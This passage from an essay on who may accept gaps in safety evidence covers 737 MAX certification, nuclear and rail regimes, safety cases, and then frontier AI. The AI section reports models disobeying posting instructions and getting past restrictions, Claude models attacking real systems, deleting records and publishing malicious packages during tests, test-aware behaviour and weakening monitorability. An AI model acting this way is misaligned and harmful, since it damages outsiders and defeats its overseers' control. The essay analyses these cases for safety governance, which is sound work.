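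The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers of airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the possible failures of any system that, like MCAS, can change the flight path without a pilot's command. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates the related findings. The FAA also approves the individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty.

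The Act also set a deadline, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss it. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for them but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Unlike the original exception, this one was made in public by elected politicians.

The Act did not assign responsibility for the deaths. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. DOT OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed designs to address new technology and exceptions like those Boeing obtained.

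### Delegation returns, 2025–2026

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. It renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years from June 2025. From 29 September that year, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA let Boeing issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, because Boeing's inspections and its own had produced similar findings over eight months (FAA, 2026).

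These certificates cover individual aircraft at the end of production. As Airways pointed out, the change does not mean that Boeing is certifying the two designs again. An inspector checks that each aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. A 737 MAX built exactly to the approved design in 2018 would still have had the original MCAS.

Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test delegation, and few regulators have a test as good. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing results, and two teams that miss the same hidden defect will produce similar findings. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, even though the FAA was issuing all 737 MAX airworthiness certificates itself at the time. A final inspection is a poor way to find missing bolts behind a cabin wall, whoever carries it out. The FAA's better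 argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time watching earlier stages of assembly.

It is uncertain whether they will use that time well. The inspector general's report on how the agency handled Boeing's factory problems was titled *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024). Meanwhile, production is rising. After the panel blew off, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 737 MAX jets a month, and by the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) described a penalty for production and safety violations involving the 737, which was about as much as Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft.

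The inspector general has opened another audit, this one of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Boeing has appointed Doug Ackerman to examine its own certification processes while the 737-10 and the 777-9 await approval, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*.

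### What the airline decides

Once an aircraft is certified to fly, the airline still decides whether it should make each flight. The airline also maintains the aircraft, trains the crew and decides what to do about defects. Its minimum equipment list sets out what may be broken on a flight and for how long. In Europe, an airline can postpone repairing a defect that affects safety only if the airline itself agrees to the delay and follows a procedure that the authority has approved, according to Sofema Online's *EASA Regulatory Drivers for Reliability & Defect Control*. Airlines therefore accept small, known risks every day, within limits that a regulator has checked in advance.

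The limits help only if the regulator can see how airlines apply them. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the inspector general found the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee the safety risks in United Airlines' maintenance.

An airline also depends on what others tell it. The night before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated on the same aircraft, and a third pilot in the cockpit worked out that cutting power to the stabiliser's motor would stop it. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stabiliser problem and how the crew had dealt with it, and the next crew did not have that information. Lion Air also did not know that its sensor-disagreement warning did not work, because Boeing had drafted a notice to airlines about the fault but never sent it. The manual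 Boeing supplied in August 2018 described the warning as if it worked. Lion Air was responsible for its maintenance and its log, but it could not accept a deficit that Boeing had not told it about.

### Can the FAA judge what Boeing knows better?

Some critics think a certification authority cannot decide independently when the applicant has most of the expertise. The FAA's oversight of Boeing gives some support to this view. The FAA office responsible had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and the inspector general found that its engineers struggled to balance certification work with oversight. After the crashes, the FAA examined the 737 MAX more closely than any aircraft in its history. Even then, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, according to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee.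 The committee had a Republican chairman, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as a Democratic complaint.

The FAA's lack of expertise explains only part of the 737 MAX case. Any competent FAA engineer could have seen the problem with a pilot taking 10 seconds to respond when the guidance assumed four, or with a powerful system relying on one sensor. The FAA needed to be told these facts, which Boeing's employees knew. Boeing's greater expertise did not prevent its own chief project engineer from approving MCAS without knowing how it worked.

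The FAA has also failed to use expertise it had. Its specialists objected to a lightning-protection feature on the 787, but its managers sided with Boeing and overruled them. Some protection for the specialists' judgement might have changed that outcome, whereas more engineers would not have. For example, the FAA could have had a duty to publish its reasons for overruling them. British nuclear licensees have a similar duty to explain to their regulator why they are rejecting their safety committee's advice.

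The critics are right that someone has to know a system well to see which questions to ask about it, and this problem is hard to fix. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an old system, which gave the FAA little reason to ask any questions. The 2020 Act responds by requiring disclosure, but the manufacturer still judges first what counts as safety-critical. The FAA can check that judgement by choosing some "minor" changes at random and testing them itself. For MCAS, such a test might have needed only a simulator and a few ordinary airline pilots.

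## What entitles anyone to accept doubt about other people's safety?

The table applies the five questions about acceptance to the four sectors, using British or European rules for defence, rail and nuclear power and American rules for civil aviation. The last row covers the earlier example of a function with ten operating modes, three of which have no supporting evidence.

| | Defence | Rail | Nuclear power | Civil aviation |
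|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes that the deficit can stand? | The project team | The company making the change | The licensee's engineers | The manufacturer |
| Who checks the proposal? | Independent auditors and reviewers | An assessor whom the company chooses and pays | Assessors inside the company, its nuclear safety committee and ONR | The manufacturer's employees acting for the FAA, and FAA engineers |
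| Who can veto it? | The Defence Safety Authority | The regulator, if the change needs authorisation | ONR | The FAA |
| Who decides to proceed? | A duty holder, or the Secretary of State for the worst risks | The company | The licensee's managers | The FAA for the design, the airline for each flight |
| Who answers for the harm? | The duty holder, and the Secretary of State in Parliament | The company | The licensee | The manufacturer or the airline, depending on the cause |
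| Who would decide about the three untested modes? | The project's responsible official, probably with a temporary ban on using them | The company, even if its assessor objects | The licensee's managers, unless ONR orders the tests | The manufacturer would class the gap, and the FAA would approve the design, possibly without reading the list |

In the first three columns, whoever runs or changes the system normally decides, and a regulator can only refuse. Civil aviation is the exception, and American nuclear power would be another. *Risk acceptance*, University of York guidance on robots and autonomous systems, also expects "the approving entities" to accept the residual risk. Defence fits the pattern loosely because the operator is part of the state.

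In every column, the people who want to go ahead make the first estimate of how much the missing evidence matters. The table has no row or cell for the people who could be hurt. The American military's user representative comes closest to speaking for them, but only for risks already rated serious or high.

### The case for the operator

People who favour leaving the decision to the operator say that it knows the system best, controls it, has the money to improve it and pays if something goes wrong.

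The operator's organisation usually knows most, but the person who signs may not, as in the Nimrod and 737 MAX cases. Organisations also lack knowledge that others hold. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement) describes a military system in which one group is responsible for training and another for operations. More realistic training is more dangerous, but it makes operations safer. If the two groups share information, they can accept some extra danger in training for a larger gain in operational safety. If each has to show only that its own part is ALARP, neither sees the total risk to the personnel, and each may transfer risk to the other without noticing.

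In real safety cases from several industries, Menon and colleagues repeatedly found the claim that a whole system's risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the risk from each hazard is. This doesn't follow, because a measure against one hazard can make another worse. In a submarine, for example, a measure against fire might make drowning more likely. An operator can therefore reasonably claim to know best about its own equipment, but that claim is weaker for a system it shares with other companies.

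The operator's control of the system is a better argument, because a ban on modes eight to ten achieves nothing unless the people who run the system enforce it. But control gives the operator a duty to manage the danger, and it isn't obvious that it also gives a right to decide how much doubt other people should live with. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) mentions landlords who skip cheap safety checks on gas heating. The landlord controls the boiler, while the tenants breathe the fumes. The average risk of death from gas across the population was only about one in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took enforcement action because the risk fell unfairly on people who rent.

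The landlord's case is also a problem for the argument from resources, because whoever can afford the missing test saves money by deciding it is unnecessary.

Liability corrects for this if the company can pay for all the harm. But suppose the developer of the ten-mode function owns only £5m. At a 2% chance of a fault, the £0.4m tests were worth £0.54m to everyone together, but only 0.02 × 0.9 × £5m, or £0.09m, to the company, because bankruptcy caps its loss at £5m instead of £30m. A company that considered only its own losses would skip the tests unless the chance of a fault was above 8.9%. For everyone together, the tests pay for themselves above 1.5%, even without the extra weight ALARP gives to safety. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but then the insurer needs to understand the untested modes.

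### The case for the state

Supporters of a public decision start from the fact that much of the harm falls on outsiders. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gives the example of a dam, where the people living nearby bear the risk while many of those who benefit live further away. This premise is true of most of the systems in the table, and it shows that somebody outside the company should have a say, though not necessarily an official.

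The second argument is that regulators are free of commercial pressure. They don't earn money when a train enters service, but governments have budgets, deadlines and favoured industries. The Nimrod team worked under a target for cutting costs, and the first American nuclear regulator also promoted nuclear power, so independence has to come from the law. HSE says that industry helped nominate the commission above it, but that the law barred the commission from directing it on a particular licence. A minister could still direct HSE on a specific matter.

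The democratic argument is harder to answer. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to discuss. HSE did so in 1988 and published the comments it received. Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed new station at Hinkley Point then examined the guidelines. Following his findings, HSE adopted a benchmark of one in 100,000 a year for the risk of death that a new nuclear station may impose on a member of the public. Its limit for large industrial plants in general stayed at one in 10,000. Public debate had produced a stricter figure, with an authority that a company's managers could not have claimed for one they set themselves.

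HSE concluded that Parliament and the public, not regulators such as itself, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Inspectors have only the authority granted by the law that created their job.

Doubt about the evidence makes it difficult to divide the work between politicians, who would choose the risk limit, and experts, who would judge whether a system meets it. As Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, experts often don't realise that the chance of their being wrong may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else.

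Some invented figures show how this can happen. Experts put the yearly risk of death from a plant at one in a million, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable. A neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that their analysis is badly wrong, in which case the true risk is one in 1,000. The neighbour's overall estimate is then:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011, or about one in 91,000.

The neighbour's figure is 11 times the experts' and narrowly fails to meet the benchmark for a new nuclear station. About 91% of it comes from the possibility of error. The neighbour may be too suspicious, but the experts are poorly placed to judge how far they should be trusted. A decision to accept an assurance deficit therefore needs both technical knowledge and some kind of public authority.

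### Six criteria for an acceptor

The premises that survive this testing give six criteria for judging anyone who claims the authority to accept a deficit. Each criterion went unmet in at least one of the cases already described.

| Criterion | What to check | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can the acceptor judge the evidence without relying on the proposer's summary? | The Nimrod project was in the hands of a relatively junior person |
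| Access to information | Does the acceptor see the known gaps, including those the proposer thinks trivial? | Boeing's chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor |
| Power to stop | Can the acceptor halt the activity and keep it halted? | A railway assessor can only write a critical report |
| Independence from the gain | Can the acceptor say no without losing money, promotion or a deadline? | Railtrack accepted the safety cases of train operators that paid it |
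| Accountability for harm | Will a named person or office face consequences if the decision was wrong? | Boeing paid for the 737 MAX, but the only person charged was acquitted |
| Standing with those exposed | Have the people at risk, or someone who can fairly speak for them, agreed that this person may decide? | Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that a safety case existed |

The criteria conflict with one another. Independent assessors tend to know less about a new system, because the people who know it best usually work for the company that built it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, note earlier reports of an imbalance in skills between the developers of safety cases and their assessors. Involving assessors early narrows the gap but, as on the railways, gives the developer more chances to win them over.

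Independence can also conflict with accountability. An official who will be blamed for an accident, but gets no credit for a useful system that arrives on time, has good reason to keep asking for more tests. Fingleton's complaint about British nuclear regulation is largely about this incentive. Giving the acceptor a share in the benefits removes the excessive caution but brings back the commercial pressure.

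Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting the people involved by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide about it. One person can have several roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. A patient who chooses an experimental insulin pump has all three, and few people would object. A manager who decides and benefits while strangers are exposed is in a much worse ethical position, even if honest and skilled.

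NASA deals with the conflict by dividing the work. Under its *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which remain in force until April 2027, one manager, not a committee, must answer for each decision to accept a risk. A technical authority, an expert who oversees the project independently, then judges whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager is senior enough to decide, and whether the risk is acceptable. If the expert disagrees on any of these points, the decision goes up one level of management. Even if the expert agrees, the manager must report the decision to that level, where someone can track how the accepted risks add up.

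This arrangement keeps the decision with someone who knows the project and gives someone outside it real power to delay the decision. It is less independent than it looks from inside, though, because the manager, the expert and the senior official who settles their dispute all belong to an agency that wants to fly.

NASA also treats a cancelled test as a possible acceptance of risk. If a team promised to test all ten modes and now wants to drop three, the manager must justify that in writing and the technical authority must respond. This rule doesn't cover tests that were never planned, so under it a team that promised to test only seven modes would not have to justify omitting the other three. The organisation that commissioned the work therefore has to agree to the plan at the start.

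### Do the people at risk have to consent?

Standing is the hardest criterion to meet. HSE based its 1988 guide on the principle that final judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear the risk and are "not matters for experts alone". Because people dread some hazards more than others, disagree about the benefits and may have ethical objections, HSE thought society could settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. In practice, the people who bear the risk get a vote and perhaps a public inquiry. HSE conceded in 2001 that some of them might never agree to a risk society had decided to tolerate.

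Whether people choose a risk does affect HSE's upper limits. HSE allows a yearly risk of death of up to one in 1,000 for workers, but only one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ...". Above these limits, benefits normally cannot justify the activity, because HSE assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to some protection. Below them, ALARP involves comparing costs with benefits.

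HSE admits that the limits "rarely bite". For instance, the risk to construction workers in 1999–2000 was about one in 21,000. Most decisions therefore depend on comparing costs, a process in which consent has no formal role. This remains current practice. HSE says its inspectors use the approach, and ONR makes tolerability central to its own decisions.

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk without their consent, nobody could drive to work. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this problem. Either a risk violates the right only above some threshold, or the right is not absolute. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, objects that a threshold based on probability alone is implausible because it ignores the benefits. HSE's framework partly avoids that objection, since a risk below the upper limit must still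 be worth taking.

*Risk Ethics* also describes contract theories, which derive moral rules from what all members of society would agree to. Extending them to risk suggests asking for the consent of everyone involved, but as a voting rule this would stop almost everything. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is about one in 22,000. Theorists can instead ask what reasonable people would agree to, but then somebody has to imagine the answer, and it will often be the person who wants to proceed.

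A more workable idea is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only as part of a fair system that also benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but most of them gain from being allowed to drive. For the three untested modes, it therefore matters who gets the £0.4m saved by skipping the tests. Patients have some reason to accept the doubt if they get a cheaper or earlier pump as a result, but none if the saving goes to shareholders. The company should be able to show where the money went, which is easier to check than what a hypothetical patient would have agreed to.

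Of the rules discussed here, NASA's comes closest to requiring consent to missing evidence. When a decision puts astronauts or pilots at risk, NASA requires their official spokespersons and their supervisors to consent formally on their behalf. This applies whether the decision accepts the risk openly or implicitly, so dropping tests of three modes in a crewed spacecraft could need the consent of the crew's representatives.

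The astronauts themselves do not have to sign. A separate NASA safety policy (2022) gives them some individual protection by letting employees refuse any work that would expose them to what they consider an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury. But an astronaut may not feel free to use that right shortly before a launch, because someone who has trained for years for one flight may not want to delay it.

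NASA's Administrator, who runs the agency, also consents to risk on behalf of the general public, unless the decision falls to a local centre director or another federal body. In some cases, following an accepted standard counts as consent. The Administrator answers to an elected president, which gives the consent some democratic basis, but is also responsible for getting the mission done. The people with the least choice about the risk therefore have the least independent spokesperson, whereas HSE sets its strictest risk limit for the same group. NASA's rule would be better if somebody outside the agency spoke for the public.

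Consent also depends on what people are told. A crew representative who agrees to a one in 500 chance of disaster, without learning that the estimate rests on an untested assumption, has not agreed to the uncertainty in that estimate. NASA requires the manager to record the assumptions behind each acceptance and review them periodically, so the representative can at least ask for that record.

### Do safety cases work?

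All of this assumes that a safety case gives the acceptor a reasonably honest list of deficits. Some engineers doubt that it does, the best known being Nancy Leveson. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, her main objections echo Haddon-Cave's findings on the Nimrod safety case. She objects that teams start from the belief that the system is safe and look for evidence that agrees, that they often write the case after the design is finished, when it is too late to change much, and that they may treat the case as paperwork.

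Leveson's point about confirmation bias matters most for acceptance. A team looking for reasons to call its system safe will find fewer gaps, so the acceptor will sign a shorter list with more confidence. Habli and colleagues treat this as a credible risk, but they reject other criticisms that rest on false premises, such as the belief that teams only write safety cases at the end of a project.

Hawkins, who led the 2011 work on separating safety arguments from confidence arguments, replies that engineers need a better process, not new diagrams or software. In his method, the writers stop after each step of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. They look for evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure the team had called impossible. They also look for information that breaks the link between a claim and its support, such as a test having used an old version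 of the software. Independent reviewers then examine the case, possibly several times during the project.

The first of these searches should have found the Nimrod's fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s. But a team can also treat challenging itself as a formality. Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump. In 2020, he, Habli and Alexander had warned that an illustrative example can explain a method without showing that it works elsewhere.

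The evidence for safety cases in general is thin. Habli and colleagues found almost no serious research on whether engineers could improve safety more by spending the money on something else. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews. Reports of successful large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Rinehart collected seven benefits claimed by supporters, including that safety cases allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did. That claim bears directly on who should accept a deficit, but nobody has tested it properly.

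Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases could face a "crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence. Their warning is significant because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method. They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards and the usual certification documents, and count safety events caused by software over five years. They expect a more rigorous argument to make little difference for familiar wheel brakes but to help more with an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They also doubt that industry would pay for the study.

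They defend safety cases by arguing that weak evidence of a benefit doesn't show that there is none. Evidence for most other safety activities is also weak, because serious accidents are rare and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice for comparison. This is a fair argument for continuing to use safety cases, but a much weaker one for relying on a safety case as the only ground for a decision. An acceptor should be able to look for gaps that the case doesn't mention, by commissioning a test or talking to the engineers who disagreed.

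The main alternative is a detailed standard for each industry that tells engineers which tests to run. Alan Wassyng and colleagues argued for something like this in 2010. Such a standard makes it harder for a team to justify skipping a test, but the committee that writes it decides which gaps don't matter, perhaps years before anyone designs the system. The FAA made this kind of decision when it set a four-second allowance for pilots to react, which failed for MCAS.

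## What doubts does a frontier AI safety case leave?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The top claim in a safety case for one of these models is much like the top claim for an insulin pump. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, the developer can explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that it does not pose unacceptable risk.

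The word "develop" matters because an AI model can take actions on real computers while its developer is training or testing it, whereas a railway signal cannot hurt passengers while engineers are designing it. Some of the safety argument therefore has to be ready before the model is finished.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

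OpenAI's guidelines ask for evidence on how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article. Another member of staff then looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company should start pausing every affected run, which makes acceptance lapse faster than in most older regimes.

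By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had introduced safety cases. The practice is very new, though, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about it "nascent". Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of EN 50129, the standard that writers of a railway signalling case can follow. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, wants to help developers agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that the institute is not trying to impose requirements.

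### Putting a number on confidence

An executive who has to approve a model might reasonably ask how confident the safety team is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to answer that for an "inability argument", which claims that a model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm. Their example was harm from helping with cyberattacks. They found it hard to justify numerical estimates of confidence, although producing them could improve the safety case.

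Small doubts in a safety case can combine into a large one. If a top claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and the team is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true if the doubts are independent. If the doubts all stem from one doubtful assumption, that figure could be close to 95%. Somebody has to judge how independent the doubts are.

Barrett and colleagues suggest making the estimates easier to reproduce by running a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and revising expert opinions, with language models in place of all the experts. An outsider could then repeat the exercise and see how it reached its figure. But a repeatable figure can still be wrong, and similar models may share a blind spot. They also propose ranking possible objections so that a developer investigates the most important ones first, which looks more useful to anyone who has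 to accept a deficit.

### Failures that the tests missed

Developers rely heavily on tests for evidence of how a model behaves, but tests cover only situations that somebody thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained to work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

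In one case, OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on a public website, despite restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. The old tests may have been adequate for those models, but they were weaker evidence about the new model because it was more persistent.

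OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions and added monitoring that covers whole sessions rather than single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

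This response was sensible, but the evidence for it has gaps. The set of replays was small, and a replay does not always lead the model to the same action. OpenAI itself graded the severity of what its safeguards missed. Tests built from past failures are good at catching those failures again, but OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do.

The function with ten operating modes was a much easier case because the team knew there were ten. Nobody has a list of modes for a general-purpose AI model, so nobody can say how much of its possible behaviour the tests have covered. The team also can't lock out untested modes that it can't identify. It can only restrict who uses the model, what they use it for, and which other systems it can access.

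### A simulation connected to the internet

The environment in which a test runs can also make its results misleading. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's task in each test was to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

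Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

In a safety case, the isolation of the test environment would be background information, like the design document in the insulin pump example. This assumption supported the claim that the test was safe to run and affected what the results meant, but it is easy to leave unexamined because it isn't about the model. Anthropic's earlier checks had not revealed misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution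 within the permitted scope. It has since added such an exercise.

Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the first three cases. When *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them in July, the company considered them closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the record, with the evidence edited to look more real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards the convenient answer. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so much on what Claude said it believed.

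UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports another incident, in which AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access but misjudged how the agents would use it, so checking the connection would not have helped.

Written reasoning may also become less useful to reviewers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study from December (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

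### Trying ACARP on the Anthropic case

ACARP, the rule for when to stop gathering evidence, is easy to apply to the internet connection. Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet takes little effort, so the team should do it. ACARP fails here only if nobody writes down the assumption about internet access.

A harder doubt remains after someone has fixed the connection. How likely is the newest model to attack a real system in similar circumstances? Anthropic's figures support very different answers:

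| Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the exercise | About 80% of attempts |
| Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in simulated tests | About 30% of attempts |
| Three incidents in about 141,000 records of cyber tests with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| Four incidents in a wider search of about 481 million records | 1 in 120 million |

The simulated tests should produce high rates because they recreate conditions in which a model had already gone wrong, while the widest search should produce a low rate because it includes many records in which the model had no reason to attack anything. None of the four describes the newest models in ordinary use with their safeguards on. Even the 30% is hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

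Suppose the developer could run a much better test that would find half of all serious faults. The test would cost £100m, mostly because of delay. The next table shows this cost as a multiple of the expected benefit. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Chance of a serious fault | Harm of £1bn | Harm of £30bn | Harm of £1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
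| 0.01% | 2,000 | 67 | 2 |

A team that chooses the middle cell could argue that the test costs too much, while a colleague who thinks the fault is ten times as likely would insist on running it. For the ten-mode function, the multiples varied by a factor of about 20, and the disagreement was already awkward. Here they vary by a factor of 100,000, and the result reflects little more than what each person already believed.

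The cost is much easier to measure. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for safety monitoring during development at 20%. A finance department can convert the delays and the extra computing into a sum of money, and managers will probably trust that sum more than a guess on the other side of the comparison.

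A record of comparable failures would reduce the guesswork, but developers have only begun to publish one. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September 2026 with six reports from the previous six months. Readers can learn from each report, but they can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how much use the six reports came from and which events the company left out. Five days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents.

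The possible scale of the harm also makes ACARP harder to apply. It could make a deficit intolerable, and a team has to address an intolerable deficit whatever the cost, so comparing costs and benefits could not justify accepting it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni treat the loss of monitoring in roughly this way in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The three safety researchers, whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in October 2026 that the industry does not yet know how to develop and deploy models safely if it cannot monitor them. They want companies that rely on monitoring to avoid developments that would weaken it further.

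That position is defensible for monitoring, because so much of the other evidence depends on monitoring, but it doesn't extend to every gap. With enough imagination, an engineer can connect almost any unknown about a powerful model to a worldwide disaster, and if such a connection is enough to make a gap intolerable, no frontier model can ever go ahead. Someone has to decide which of those scenarios are credible, without past disasters to compare them with.

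Frontier models also change quickly. By the time Anthropic published its September assessment, it already had two newer models to compare with Mythos 5. If a developer expects to replace a model within weeks, under ACARP it has less reason to gather evidence about that model. Each omission may be reasonable on its own, but the same gap can pass from one model to the next. If each of ten successive models has an independent 0.1% chance of having an undetected serious fault, the chance that at least one does is about 1%.

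The developer should instead count the benefit to every model it can use the test on. In the middle cell, a £100m test that worked equally well for ten models at no extra cost would have a multiple of 0.67 instead of 6.7, and the team should pay for it. The saving depends on the test remaining valid. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that a test can go out of date when a new model keeps trying for longer.

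### Rules that AI cannot borrow unchanged

Several parts of the older regimes depend on conditions that frontier AI lacks. The American military uses a risk matrix to decide who signs off on a risk, which requires a believable probability. A type certificate works because the design stays fixed, so an inspector can compare each new aircraft with it. British nuclear licensees can review a safety case every ten years because a reactor changes slowly. User concurrence requires identifiable users, but if a failure could cause harm worldwide, everyone is exposed.

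An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a train door cannot do. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether this happens. A thousand clean test results may therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a door.

Other rules transfer better because they were written for cases where evidence is missing. The American military's rule for unfinished software analysis and EASA's rule for unverified requirements both keep missing evidence out of the lowest categories, and British nuclear licensees decide how much checking to do based on the worst that could happen. A developer could adopt versions of all these rules now, and the lack of good probabilities is a reason to do so. The military's rule needs an agreed list of the work that counts as finished, which AISI's effort on good practice might eventually supply.

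### The reply from early aviation and nuclear power

Defenders of the AI companies can reply that the older industries had none of these advantages at the start either. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States did not pass its first federal law on aircraft safety until 1926. The Atomic Energy Commission had no long record of similar reactors when it let construction of one begin near Detroit. Much of the evidence regulators use today comes from operating early machines and investigating their accidents.

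This is a good answer to the objection that nobody may accept a doubt about AI until the field has a mature record, since the record can't exist before anyone accepts a doubt. It gives less support to a developer who wants to proceed as if the record existed. Even the Detroit reactor had to approach full power in steps. OpenAI's limited internal access in July follows a similar idea, but there were no public hearings.

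The comparison also has limits. Builders could finish and inspect a reactor before loading the fuel, but Anthropic's models harmed outsiders during tests that were supposed to come before release. An early aircraft could kill the people on board and some on the ground, whereas a developer can run many copies of one model at once, all with the same fault. Aircraft of one design fly for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash can make thousands of later flights safer. A developer may replace an AI model before investigators learn the lessons from its failures, so those lessons have to carry over to its successors.

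## Should the developer's leadership decide?

At the large AI companies, senior executives already decide whether to go ahead with a model despite remaining doubts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". That is clearer than the European railway rules, which don't specify who in the company has to sign.

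### From test results to a decision

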